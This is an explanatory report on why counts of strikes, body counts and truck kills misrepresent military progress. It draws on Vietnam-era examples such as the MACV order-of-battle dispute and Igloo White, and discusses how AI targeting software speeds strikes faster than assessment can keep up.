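# Measuring Whether AI-Enabled Military Campaigns Achieve Their Stated Aims

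## How the success of a military campaign is measured

A military campaign is a series of operations that a government or commander orders for a purpose beyond the fighting, such as making an army leave a province or ending a weapons programme. Measuring its success means finding out whether the campaign achieved that purpose. Armed forces also count things like flights, bombs dropped and enemy dead, and AI software now helps some forces find and strike targets much faster than human staffs could alone. These counts are much easier to get than evidence that the campaign achieved its purpose, and people often mistake them for that evidence.

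The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. On 6 April, CENTCOM, the US headquarters for the Middle East, reported in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) that more than 13,000 targets had been struck. At the end of August, Price (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, in *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted*, that US forces had had tactical success against Iran's military but that some of the president's other key objectives remained unfulfilled. One of the main goals by then was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and had been largely closed since the war started. Reopening it had not been an original goal. The two reports are consistent, because the number of targets struck does not measure progress toward a war's aims.

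In this report, a stated aim is the result that a government or commander publicly names as the purpose of a campaign. Aims can change, so anyone who judges a campaign has to specify which aim they mean and when it was announced.

### From a radar site to a war aim

Suppose a country loses a border province to a neighbour's army and starts bombing, with the stated aim of making that army withdraw. A radar in the province guides the neighbour's anti-aircraft missiles, and while it works, bombers cannot safely reach the supply roads behind the front. Several steps connect putting this radar on a target list to getting the province back, and any of them can fail.

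| Link | At the radar site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Target chosen | Staff officers put the site on the target list | The list and the intelligence behind it |
| Target struck | A bomb lands on the hill | Flight logs, video from the aircraft or the bomb |
| Physical damage | The antenna lies in pieces | Photographs from drones and satellites |
| Loss of function | The crew can no longer track aircraft | Radio listening: does the radar still transmit? |
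| Change in the whole system | The neighbour's air defences have a gap | Missile launches, traffic between other radars and the batteries |
| Change in behaviour | The neighbour's commanders decide that they cannot hold on | Intercepted messages, prisoners, troop movements, archives years later |
| Stated aim | The army leaves the province | Anyone can see it, but people dispute the cause |

The evidence is strongest on whether the attacker struck its planned targets, because its own staff wrote the target list and its own aircraft filmed the strikes. The evidence is weaker on physical damage, which the attacker has to observe from outside, and weaker still on whether the enemy's equipment works, since a silent radar may be broken or its crew may have switched it off. It is weakest on what foreign commanders think, which the attacker has to infer.

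Other possible causes also accumulate with each step. Few things besides a bomb will shatter an antenna on a given night, but an army may leave a province because of unrest at home, a ceasefire or a threat on another border. Whether the troops have left is easier to observe than whether the radar works, but the connection between their departure and the bomb on the hill is the hardest in the table to establish.

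As a rough illustration, if each of the six steps from one row to the next has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous step has succeeded, the whole chain has about a 26% chance of succeeding (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Campaigns strike many targets, partly so that no single miss matters. This helps at the top of the chain, where misses are mostly independent. It helps much less at the bottom, because if the neighbour's government has resolved to hold the province whatever the losses, every strike fails to achieve the aim for the same reason.

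In the commentary *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, DeWees (2018), a US Air Force captain then studying judgment and decision-making at Harvard, explained why people misjudge the effects of military action even when they try to be honest. He defined an effect as a change in an adversary's intentions. Nobody can see intentions, and they form over days and weeks as reactions spread among people who saw the bomb or only heard about it. He argued that people faced with such a hard question answer an easier one. They report the effect that they or their boss want, imagine a single stereotyped enemy instead of many different ones, or consider only the here and now. He added that people tend to overestimate how afraid an adversary will be and underestimate how angry. This matters because frightened people see more risk in fighting on, while angry people see less.

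### Damage, performance and effectiveness

Battle damage assessment covers the middle of the chain. It is the estimate that analysts make, after a strike, of what the strike damaged and what the enemy can no longer do. US joint doctrine, the common rules for all the services, divides the work into three phases:

- Phase 1 estimates physical damage. Analysts compare pictures of the hill before and after the strike and report, for instance, that the antenna is down and the operators' cabin is intact.
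- Phase 2 estimates functional damage, which means how far the radar can still do its job and how long repairs would take. An intact cabin and a spare antenna in a nearby barn might mean two days.
- Phase 3 looks at the target system, here the neighbour's whole network of radars, missile batteries and command posts. If two other radars cover the same valley, the network may have lost almost nothing.

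The later phases need more kinds of intelligence and more time, and both are scarce in a fast campaign. Public statements tend to cover only the earliest phase, or not even that. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) notes that the top US general announced that his forces had struck every factory making Iran's Shahed attack drones, but did not distinguish damaged sites from destroyed ones. US intelligence officials reportedly thought that up to half of the drones might have survived.

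A bare count of targets does not reflect how the military itself values them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) define a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary", and hold that its importance comes from what it could contribute to the commander's objective. By that standard, a vital radar matters far more than a disused one, but each adds one to the total.

Military staffs distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance shows whether forces did a task and did it well, such as the number of flights against radar sites or the share of bombs that landed where the crew aimed. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the task changed the enemy or the situation as intended, such as how many times a week enemy missile batteries fire at aircraft. *Operation Assessment* (ALSSA, 2026), a manual that the US services share,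 sums up performance as "Are we doing things right?" and effectiveness as "Are we doing the right things?" It adds that measures of performance are usually simple to choose and measures of effectiveness usually hard. This partly explains why there are so many measures of performance.

Completing a task does not prove that it had the intended effect. According to ALSSA, forces may have done the wrong task or done the right one badly, or the enemy may have countered it. For example, bombing a radar on a hill may not cut off missile crews' data if the crews were using another radar all along, the bomb missed a critical part, or the enemy drove up a replacement overnight.

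The manual works through an example in which the objective is air superiority around a capital city, the desired effect is to degrade enemy air forces there to less than 30 percent, and the task is to attack enemy airfields. Performance is measured by the change in the number of attack flights against those airfields. For effectiveness, the manual suggests measuring changes in the number of contacts with the enemy, enemy combat patrols, and pessimistic messages among the enemy's people. None of these measures counts the aircraft the enemy has left. An air force that hid its aircraft in shelters to save them for later would appear badly degraded on nearly all of them. The manual also does not say what the 30 percent is a percentage of, though elsewhere it tells staffs to record a baseline before an operation starts. Its example of a good baseline is two years of attack records from a border.

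Staffs can also confuse the two kinds of measure when reporting to the commander. ALSSA warns against charts that mark current progress on a scale from red to green. Without a defined standard, the staff moves the marker towards green as units complete tasks, regardless of what has happened to the enemy.

### What AI software speeds up

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets, priorities or actions to the people who decide. The best-known American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. These systems do several jobs that analysts used to do by hand.

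An image-recognition model trained on many labelled pictures might mark a shape on the hill as a probable radar and attach a confidence score. The software would then compare that position with other data, such as a transmission that a listening aircraft picked up from the same spot an hour earlier. It would place the site on a list ranked by the commander's priorities and match it with an aircraft and a bomb that could reach it that day. An officer would then approve or reject the proposal.

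All of this speeds up the first two links, choosing the target and striking it. Software can also help assess physical damage, because image models are good at comparing two photographs of the same hill. It helps less in judging whether the radar still works, where the evidence may be only that it has stopped transmitting, which is ambiguous. It helps even less in predicting what the neighbour's commanders will do. The later links therefore mostly do not speed up. If analysts can assess 50 strikes a day and the air force makes 40, they can look at every one. If software helps the air force make 200, they can look at a quarter. The air force then carries out more strikes but knows less about each one, unless the assessment staff grows as well.

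DeWees hoped that AI could work at the other end of the chain. He proposed training algorithms to recognise fear and anger in text, faces and voices, and then to predict from past cases which of the two an attack would provoke. He argued that a program would not distort measurements to please its superiors. He conceded that it would be only as good as its training data, which is a serious limitation, because someone must first label past attacks by the reaction they actually caused, and armies lack that information. Detecting anger in an intercepted call also does not show whether the speaker's army will stay in the province.

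### Why people dispute the figures

Informed people dispute many of the numbers in this field. These disputes have different sources, and knowing the source matters because what would settle one kind of dispute may not settle another.

Sometimes the military knows the result but keeps the evidence secret. The air force may have recordings which prove that the radar never transmitted again, but publishing them would reveal how well it can detect radar signals. Outsiders get a summary and must decide whether to trust it. Declassifying the evidence can settle the question, sometimes decades later.

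The result of a strike is unknown when nobody observes it. Cloud may cover the target for four days, or every drone may be busy elsewhere, so the strike is logged without a picture of the aftermath. Officials can publish totals before much of the assessment is done. When the Pentagon presented its results against Iran in April 2026, before comprehensive combat assessments were complete, the analyst Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told DefenseScoop (2026) to treat the figures "with real skepticism".

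Interested reporting comes from people who stand to gain or lose from the figure they report. The squadron wants credit for the radar, the minister wants to show progress, and the neighbour wants the world to believe that the bomb hit an empty field. According to a US Department of War account of testimony to lawmakers, the admiral who commanded the Iran campaign said 90 percent of Iran's defence industrial base was "destroyed", but also made the different claim that the industry behind its drones, missiles and navy was "degraded by 90%". A figure from an interested source can still be right, and it is much more credible when someone with the opposite interest confirms it.

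Deception means deliberately planting false evidence. A defender might build a plywood radar, or burn tyres beside a real one so that it looks wrecked from above. More observation of the same kind may not help, and it can make analysts more confident in the wrong answer. If the same image model picks targets and assesses damage, it can mistake a good decoy for a radar worth bombing and then, after the strike, for a destroyed radar.

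### When the measure becomes the goal, and what would have happened anyway

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or judged by it. For example, the number of radars destroyed may be a fair guide to the state of the neighbour's air defences until the air force starts promoting squadron commanders according to that number. Squadrons then have reason to attack old, poorly defended radars, record damaged radars as destroyed, and bomb wrecks again. The count can become misleading without anyone lying outright. A system that proposes more targets makes this worse if commanders treat a longer target list as an achievement, because the software can lengthen the list without any change in the war.

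Any claim that a tool or campaign caused a change depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without that tool or campaign. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. If missile launches over the province fall by half after the strike on the hill, the strike may be the reason, or the batteries may have run short of missiles. A measure of effectiveness shows only that something changed between observations. ALSSA therefore advises analysts to be cautious about causes, to test several explanations, including implausible ones, and to look for ways their preferred explanation could be wrong. In one of its examples, enemy air defences shoot at stealth aircraft more often than before. The obvious explanation is that the enemy's radars have improved, but the manual advises the analyst to ask whether the enemy is using radar to track the aircraft at all.

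Evaluating a campaign that uses AI tools involves two counterfactuals that are easy to confuse. Judging the campaign means comparing it with no bombing or with another policy, such as negotiation. Judging the software means comparing the campaign with the same campaign run by a staff without it, which researchers can only approximate, for example through exercises. Software can work very well in a campaign that fails, or add nothing to one that succeeds. If the staff would have found a radar by hand one day later, the software saved one day at that site.

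## Vietnam: body counts and the size of the enemy

The United States sent ground troops to Vietnam in 1965 to stop communist forces from taking over the South. Those forces were the Viet Cong, an insurgent movement rooted in the South's villages, and regular units of the North Vietnamese army. The stated aim was a non-communist South Vietnam that could survive on its own. Vietnam had no front line, so commanders could not follow progress on a map as they had in the Second World War. The enemy often left a district when American troops arrived and came back after they had gone. The US headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), collected more than 180 kinds of figures to work out how the war was going. The best known was the body count, the reported number of enemy dead.

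### Why attrition needed a count of the dead

Attrition means wearing an enemy down by destroying its forces faster than it can replace them. It became a formal goal in February 1966, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk met MACV's commander, General William Westmoreland, in Honolulu. They set him several targets for the year, such as bringing 235,000 more people under the South Vietnamese government's protection and opening more roads and railways. They also told him to be destroying enemy troops by December as fast as the enemy could field them. Officers called the moment when enemy losses overtook replacements the crossover point.

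*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a US Army officer's history of how the army measured progress in Vietnam, reports that Westmoreland ranked this last goal highest. He compared South Vietnam to a house. Guerrillas and political agents were termites eating at the foundations, and the enemy's large regular units were bully boys waiting nearby with crowbars. He thought American troops had to drive off the bully boys before anyone could deal with the termites. Putting attrition first determined what the army measured. In the words of his chief intelligence officer, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

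The American army used body counts to measure success before Vietnam. Gartner and Myers (1994), in *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars*, linked their use to the kind of war the army was fighting. During the first year in Korea, the front moved up and down the peninsula, so territory showed who was winning. After the line settled in the spring of 1951, gaining ground was no longer the main aim, and enemy dead became a sign of success. In Vietnam, the army relied on enemy dead from the start because gaining ground was not its main aim.

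During Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, US units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Viet Cong division in Tay Ninh province, north-west of Saigon. The survivors withdrew towards their bases in Cambodia and quietly returned once the American combat units had left. The Viet Cong still had a political hold on the villages after the operation. The casualty figure may have been a fair record of the fighting, but MACV could not use it to determine who governed the province.

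### From the battlefield to Saigon

In 1966, MACV's rules let units count any dead male of fighting age as an enemy killed, along with anyone else known to have carried arms. A thirty-year-old farmer killed by a stray shell could therefore be counted as an enemy soldier. The rules excluded probable kills and held observers in aircraft to the same standard as soldiers on the ground.

Patrols often could not walk over the battlefield. When they could, soldiers rarely marked the bodies they had counted, so the next unit might count them again. Artillery and bombs left some bodies in pieces, so one unit accepted a canteen as evidence of a dead soldier. After a battle near Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division reported 199 Viet Cong dead and estimated another 300 from the air. Daddis found that once such estimates had entered MACV's reporting system, few people asked whether anyone had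 seen the bodies.

Headquarters also wanted numbers faster than units could produce them. When a long siege of a Special Forces camp near Pleiku ended in 1965, the commander, Major Charles Beckwith, refused to give an enemy casualty figure until his men had been outside the wire. By the time he reported forty, headquarters in Saigon had announced five times as many. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, includes a similar account from Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces against Iraq in 1991. He recalled that superiors would ask for his body count over the radio and, when he had none, tell him to make one up. He would answer 250 so they would leave him alone. A low count could also keep a commander from being promoted, according to the chapter.

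Short tours made this worse. An officer usually led a unit in the field for six to twelve months, which was long enough to report many enemy dead but not to win over a village. Some units held formal contests. The 25th Infantry Division gave its platoons ten points for each "possible" body, a hundred for a captured crew-served weapon such as a machine gun, and two hundred for a tactical radio. A platoon lost five hundred points for each American killed, so fifty possible bodies offset one American death. The division was rewarding a kind of claim that MACV's rules excluded.

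The most notorious case was Operation Speedy Express, in which the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead. Its commander, Major General Julian Ewell, later received a higher command. The division captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies (Askonas 2017, *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*). That ratio is what one would expect if many of the dead had been unarmed, but it does not by itself prove that most were civilians, because retreating guerrillas carry off rifles.

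In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had run operations analysis at MACV, sent an anonymous questionnaire of 60 items to 173 army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. According to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, 64 percent replied, and 61 percent of these described body counts as "often inflated". Fifty-five percent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead relative to one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress.

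By these percentages, about 68 of the roughly 111 generals who answered thought the counts were often inflated. That is about two in five of all the generals Kinnard asked, and those who did not answer may have held different views. On the other hand, these men had built their careers partly on the numbers they were now disowning. The History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces a comment in which one of them wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command.

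### How wrong was the total?

False reports from battalions do not necessarily make the national total too high, but analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office thought it was. Their estimates of enemy killed were 29 percent below MACV's for 1966 and 34 percent below for 1967, though they could not say how much of the gap came from double-counting, invention or dead civilians. Askonas argues that MACV's count was probably off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, judging by what is now known of North Vietnamese losses. He adds that more of the reported deaths came from artillery and bombing than from small patrols, and that staff assessed the artillery and bombing deaths more cautiously. Observers at Lo Khe estimated 300 dead from the air, which is a reason to doubt that staff were more cautious.

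*The War in Numbers* better explains a roughly correct total as the result of two large errors that cancelled out. Units reported many deaths that had not happened, and many communist soldiers died where nobody could count them, under bombing, from disease or after comrades had carried them away. The Americans claimed 851,000 killed between 1965 and 1972. The communist government later put its side's losses over the whole war at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. Its figures are so round that they are probably rough estimates too, and they cover a longer period, but they give no sign that the American total was wildly high.

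A total that is correct only because its errors cancel out is of limited use. Suppose a province reports 100 enemy dead, but 30 of them were civilians or never existed, and another 30 enemy soldiers died unseen and were not counted. The total is correct, but anyone who uses such counts to compare two battalions, or this month with last month, is mostly comparing how units report.

### The crossover arithmetic

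The crossover point depended on the difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either could make defeat look like success. The table uses invented figures. Each month, MACV reports 10,000 enemy dead, and the enemy recruits or sends south 8,000 new soldiers.

| Case | Actual deaths | Replacements | Change in a month | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported death is real | 10,000 | 8,000 | −2,000 | −24,000 |
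| 80% are real | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% are real | 7,000 | 8,000 | +1,000 | +12,000 |
| 70% are real, and 3,000 more die unseen | 10,000 | 8,000 | −2,000 | −24,000 |

Headquarters receives the same report in all four cases. In the first case, the enemy will eventually run out of soldiers, and in the third it grows by 12,000 a year. Replacements matter as much as deaths. Even if every reported death is real, the enemy also grows by 1,000 a month if it finds 11,000 new men a month instead of 8,000. MACV had no way to count recruits in villages it did not control.

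For every hundred known dead, MACV added 28 enemy soldiers, and by 1967 it added 35, to allow for men who later died of their wounds or were permanently disabled. The adjustment was reasonable in principle, because a man who cannot fight again is a loss, but it also multiplied any error already in the count. In the 70 percent case, 3,000 false deaths would add another 1,050 false casualties.

The figures for 1966 did not look like a crossover. MACV counted 57,000 enemy dead in the first half of the year, but its August estimate of enemy strength was 282,000, up 52,000 from January. Either the enemy had more than replaced its losses, or analysts were only then discovering units that had existed for some time. Neither explanation suggests that the force was shrinking. Even so, MACV's intelligence chief expected attrition to bring decisive results by mid-1967.

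The calculation also assumed that the Americans could raise enemy losses by fighting harder. One army report found that the enemy had started 88 percent of the fighting. Systems Analysis concluded that communist forces lost large numbers of men only when they chose to stand and fight, however active allied forces were. A commander who can decline battle can keep his losses below his replacements indefinitely. More American patrols would then kill few additional enemy soldiers. Ukraine's goal of inflicting 50,000 Russian losses a month relies on similar arithmetic, although Russia has been the side attacking.

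### Who counted as the enemy

To know whether the enemy was shrinking, MACV also needed to know how large it was. It kept an order of battle, which listed enemy units and their strengths in four groups: regular combat troops, support troops, irregulars and political staff. The irregulars included full-time village guerrillas and part-time militias that the Viet Cong called self-defence and secret self-defence forces. MACV's figure for irregulars stayed at 112,760 from May 1966 to October 1967, and its figure for political staff stayed at 39,175 for even longer, because nobody was seriously estimating either.

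By December 1966, Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had concluded from captured documents and other raw reports that the enemy had about 600,000 people in South Vietnam. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer who wrote the agency's history of the dispute, shows that Adams was less isolated than he later claimed. Many colleagues thought 600,000 was too high but agreed that MACV's total was far too low. George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the agency's director, Richard Helms, was one of them. In May 1967, CIA analysts accepted MACV's number for regular troops but disputed nearly everything else (CIA 1967).

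| Group | MACV's list, May 1967 | CIA, May 1967 | Joint estimate, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular combat troops | 115,000 | 115,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | About 25,000 (the remainder) | 75,000–100,000 | Outside the total |
| Irregulars | 112,760 | About 200,000 | 70,000–90,000 guerrillas; militias left out |
| Political staff | 39,175 | About 80,000 | Outside the total |
| Total | 292,000 | About 500,000 | At most 208,000 |

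The figures in the last column came out of a dispute that lasted most of the year. In May 1967, MACV's own intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to raise the estimate of irregulars by more than half and double the estimate of political staff. Westmoreland blocked the change and ordered a review. In July, Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the order of battle section, told a CIA analyst that he privately agreed with an estimate of 500,000, but "our hands are tied; this is a command position".

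MACV officers argued that evidence on the militias was thin, that their members were part-time villagers of little military importance, and that adding them to a list of regiments would mislead people. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, also wrote in August that counting them would raise the total above 420,000, when the press had been given a figure of about 299,000. He expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". His concern was reasonable, because a higher total from a recount would not mean the enemy had grown. But MACV could have addressed it by recalculating the earlier totals in the same way and publishing both series.

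CIA analysts replied that the militias did real military work. The CIA's Saigon station noted that the allies used uniformed full-time troops for much of the work that the Viet Cong's part-timers did. Carver protested to the Pentagon that the enemy quite often gave irregulars combat tasks. Removing the militias from the enemy's listed strength also distorted the crossover calculation. The counting rules included dead militiamen in the body count, so if they had never been listed, MACV was subtracting them from a force to which it had not added them, and that force would seem to shrink faster than it really did.

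Carver took a team to Saigon in September to settle the matter. He cabled Helms that MACV seemed to be under orders not to exceed 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the programme to bring villages under government control, told Carver that estimating the number of irregulars would produce a politically unacceptable total. After three days Carver gave way. The two sides agreed on 249,000 for the military force and listed 85,000 political staff separately, with no number for the militias.

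Participants later disagreed about whether Helms had ordered Carver to settle. Helms said he did not remember doing so, but that the agencies had needed to agree and the particular figure had not mattered. He was also arguing with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam worked, and may not have wanted a second dispute. Some senior CIA officials defended the deal on its merits. The agency's head of analysis, R. Jack Smith, thought the higher figure rested on "spongy" evidence.

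The agencies issued their joint judgement, Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67 (copy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison), on 13 November 1967. They explained that they had left the political apparatus out of the military order of battle because its functions were not mainly military. They acknowledged in the text that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger than the military total, but few senior officials would have remembered that caveat after seeing the table at the front. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000, so a reader comparing the two would have concluded that the enemy had lost about a third of its strength. MACV's own total had dropped from 295,840 to 235,852 between September and October, when MACV removed the militias and political staff from its list, even though its figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen.

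### Tet and the trial

On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was certainly losing. Ten weeks later, at the end of January 1968, communist forces launched the Tet offensive, attacking 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals, along with Saigon and most allied airfields. They failed to hold the cities and lost huge numbers of men, but the scale of the offensive persuaded many Americans that officials had misled them about the war.

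Tet did not prove that Adams was right about the militias. Carver argued afterwards that the enemy's failure to follow up its attacks showed that the agreed figures had been about right. *The War in Numbers* contains strong evidence against this argument. After the first assaults, heavy fighting continued without a break for twenty-one weeks and killed an average of 403 Americans a week. MACV had also undercounted the troops that everyone agreed should be counted. Its order of battle for 31 January showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South, but by July it admitted that the January figure should have been 93,501. The command's preference for a low total had affected its count of regular troops as well as the disputed categories.

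Better numbers might not have prevented the surprise, however, because analysts at CIA headquarters had misjudged the enemy's intentions, and a higher count of militiamen would not have corrected that. In three assessments in November and December, the CIA's Saigon station had warned that the enemy was preparing an all-out offensive. The headquarters analysts disbelieved the station because they expected North Vietnam to continue a patient war of attrition. Carver forwarded one of the warnings to the White House with a note questioning its assumptions.

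Adams filed a formal complaint in May 1968, according to the CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), and in 1975 he accused MACV in *Harper's* of deliberately underestimating the size of the enemy. In January 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary that made a similar charge against Westmoreland, who sued for libel, seeking $120 million. The trial ran from late 1984 into early 1985. McChristian and Hawkins, who had both served under Westmoreland, testified that the 300,000 limit was a political decision and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, before the jury could decide. CBS paid him nothing and stated that it had never meant to call him unpatriotic or disloyal.

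The trial ended without a verdict, so the documents it brought out matter more than its result. The historian Edwin Moïse says they contain a huge amount of information about US intelligence and communist forces. Prados writes in *New Introduction*, a preface to a reissue of Adams's memoir, that Moïse accepted Adams's main argument in his later history of Tet. Helms never accepted it and thought Adams's crusade had become an obsession.

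### Bad numbers or a bad strategy

Daddis argues that MACV's real failure was that nobody agreed on what the army was trying to do. He considers it too simple to blame the body count for the American failure, as critics often do, either because it was false or because it measured the wrong thing. MACV also tracked road traffic, air sorties, leaflets, village security scores and much else. Counting enemy dead made sense where American troops were fighting North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands. It meant very little in a Mekong Delta village, where the question was whether families would pay taxes to the government or to the Viet Cong. Without an agreed order of priorities, staff officers had no reason to prefer one figure to another, so they gathered more of them. At one commanders' conference they showed Westmoreland sixty-five charts on progress.

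Askonas goes further in defending headquarters. He thinks MACV had a reasonable idea of how many enemy soldiers it was killing, and that its worst mistakes were about how many losses North Vietnam would accept and how far it could control them. In his view, body counts did their damage lower down, among officers whom the army judged by the numbers they reported. He suggests the figure would have stayed useful if MACV had been able to count the dead in secret. This is Goodhart's law, and it implies that a better measure would not have helped for long if promotions had depended on it too.

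The final totals support the view that strategy was the larger problem. Even on the American count of 851,000, communist forces lost nearly three times as many soldiers between 1965 and 1972 as MACV listed in total in 1967. North Vietnam kept sending men, and its army took Saigon in April 1975. An accurate body count would have shown much earlier that the crossover was not happening, which might have changed minds in Washington, but it could not have shown how many deaths the leaders in Hanoi would tolerate.

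In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a 2012 RAND Corporation study based on Vietnam and Afghanistan, Ben Connable argued that headquarters cannot assess a counterinsurgency by adding up figures from the whole country, because the same number means different things in different districts. He wanted commanders at each level to write an assessment explaining their data in its local context and pass it up with the lower-level reports attached. Such reports would have preserved the difference between the highlands and the delta, but an officer in Schwarzkopf's position would still have been writing for superiors who wanted good news and decided whether he was promoted.

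## Vietnam: computers that counted trucks and graded villages

During the same war, American staffs ran two computer systems that took in far more reports than any officer could read. One tracked trucks on North Vietnam's supply routes through Laos. The other graded the security of hamlets, the small settlements that made up South Vietnamese villages. Commanders used both systems to help decide where to send aircraft, and officials read the figures from both as measures of progress, though neither system was AI in today's sense.

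### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of supply routes in the jungle of southern Laos, made up of roads, footpaths, waterways and pipelines. In 1966 Robert McNamara concluded that bombing North Vietnam had failed, and he asked a group of scientists called the Jasons for an alternative. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, they proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors along the trail, which they thought the military could perhaps install in about a year. The sensor system that followed was codenamed Igloo White.

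Aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors in Laos, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. The sensors buried themselves in the ground, leaving only an antenna disguised as a small tree or bush. Some detected vibrations from passing trucks, and others had microphones. Relay aircraft passed the signals to Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, where Task Force Alpha processed them on IBM computers.

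Planners laid the sensors in strings along a road, so that staff could work out a convoy's speed from the times at which it set off each one. Suppose trucks set off one sensor at 10:00 and another, a kilometre further on, at 10:03. They are travelling at 20 kilometres an hour and should reach a bend five kilometres beyond the second sensor at 10:18. A fighter crew could bomb the bend at that time, in the dark, without seeing a truck. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official US Air Force history, reports that one visiting general thought the centre was tracking traffic with a delay of less than five minutes. But Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, the command responsible for the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove the method had destroyed a single truck.

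The Air Force ran seven campaigns against the trail between autumn 1968 and spring 1972, all under the name Commando Hunt. They aimed to cut the flow of men and supplies enough to disrupt North Vietnam's plans for conquering the South, not to seal South Vietnam's borders. The number of trucks destroyed was at best an early sign of such disruption.

### What counted as a destroyed truck

Optimistic claims about trucks began before the computers were fully operational. In November 1967, Seventh Air Force pilots reported destroying 531 trucks in Laos and damaging 198. The CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* quotes William Sullivan, the US ambassador to Laos, as predicting that at this rate all the trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail would be gone by the end of the year.

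Three years later the trucks were still running. The Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 of them in the campaign from October 1970 to April 1971, a monthly rate about four times the one that had impressed Sullivan. Claims over four dry seasons totaled 46,000.

Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, said a truck counted as killed only if it exploded or burned. This was stricter than counting every hit, but crews still had to judge what was burning, at night and under fire. AC-130 gunship crews, who accounted for about three-fifths of the 1970–71 total, tried to record their attacks on videotape. Fires and explosions blinded the cameras, so photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and even a verified hit might not have destroyed the truck. The Seventh Air Force later changed its criteria, but this cut the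 season's total by only about 1,500 trucks, or 7 percent.

Officers disagreed about the claims at the time. Fairbrother insisted that his crews had destroyed every truck they claimed. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in an air control centre, called the numbers "impossible to prove". The commander of another special operations unit suspected that the pilots who spotted targets were telling commanders what they wanted to hear, much as infantry officers did with body counts.

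An increase in claimed truck kills could be mistaken for an improvement in skill. CHECO (2020), a wartime Air Force report later posted online, covers the B-57G, a bomber refitted to hunt trucks at night. It reports that crews destroyed or damaged about 0.72 trucks per flight during a 90-day evaluation and 2.0 per flight in the following two months, and gives part of the credit to the aircraft's incendiary and laser-guided bombs. Secondary fires and explosions also increased sharply, which supports the higher figure, but a dry-season rise in traffic could have had the same effect. Slay later called the aircraft a "disaster" because haze dulled its sensors and it could stay over the trail for an hour at most.

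The truck claims were easier to check than the body count, because analysts had some idea of how many trucks North Vietnam had. Task Force Alpha's own analysts estimated that about 3,375 were in southern Laos at any given time. The claims for 1970–71 were six times that number. That total was not impossible, because crews could hit the same truck twice and mechanics could repair damaged ones. But roughly half of the claims, about 10,000 in under seven months, were for trucks destroyed. North Vietnam had been acquiring fewer than 6,000 new trucks a year, so if the claims had been right, the trail should have run out of trucks. General William Momyer, a former Seventh Air Force commander who thought the campaign had worked, conceded that claims sometimes came to twice the enemy's whole inventory.

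North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971. Nalty thinks Hanoi was more likely preparing for its next offensive than replacing heavy losses, since 80 percent of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before that offensive began.

### Hidden roads and the supplies that arrived

North Vietnamese soldiers learned to recognise a sensor drop. Major General Dinh Duc Thieu said that the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run and that the object seemed to fall more slowly. Troops could then search for the sensors and destroy or avoid them. They could also deceive them, perhaps simply by playing a recording of truck noise. Stories that drivers circled the sensors to imitate a large convoy are less certain, and the website *Tales from the Ho Chi Minh Trail Igloo White* repeats them as unverified. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*,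 call the project "at best, mildly successful" and easily spoofed. They see it as an early case of armed forces fighting according to a digital picture of the enemy that leaves out whatever their sensors cannot measure, a habit they say persists in today's AI-supported targeting.

Hiding the roads probably mattered more than fooling the sensors. Sensors could detect traffic only on routes that analysts already knew about, and the trail may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths. By January 1973, trucks could drive its whole length under trees and camouflage, including potted plants, and come into the open only to cross streams. Convoys also set out in the gap between the departure of daytime aircraft in the late afternoon, when ground crews changed shifts, and the arrival of the night patrols.

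American officials disagreed widely about how much got through.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of supplies that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force, just after the campaign | 1970–71 dry season | 11.7% of 60,158 tons |
| Momyer, a few years later | 1970–71 dry season | About 25% |
| Thomas Thayer, an analyst of the war for the Defense Secretary's office | The campaign as a whole | More than two-thirds |
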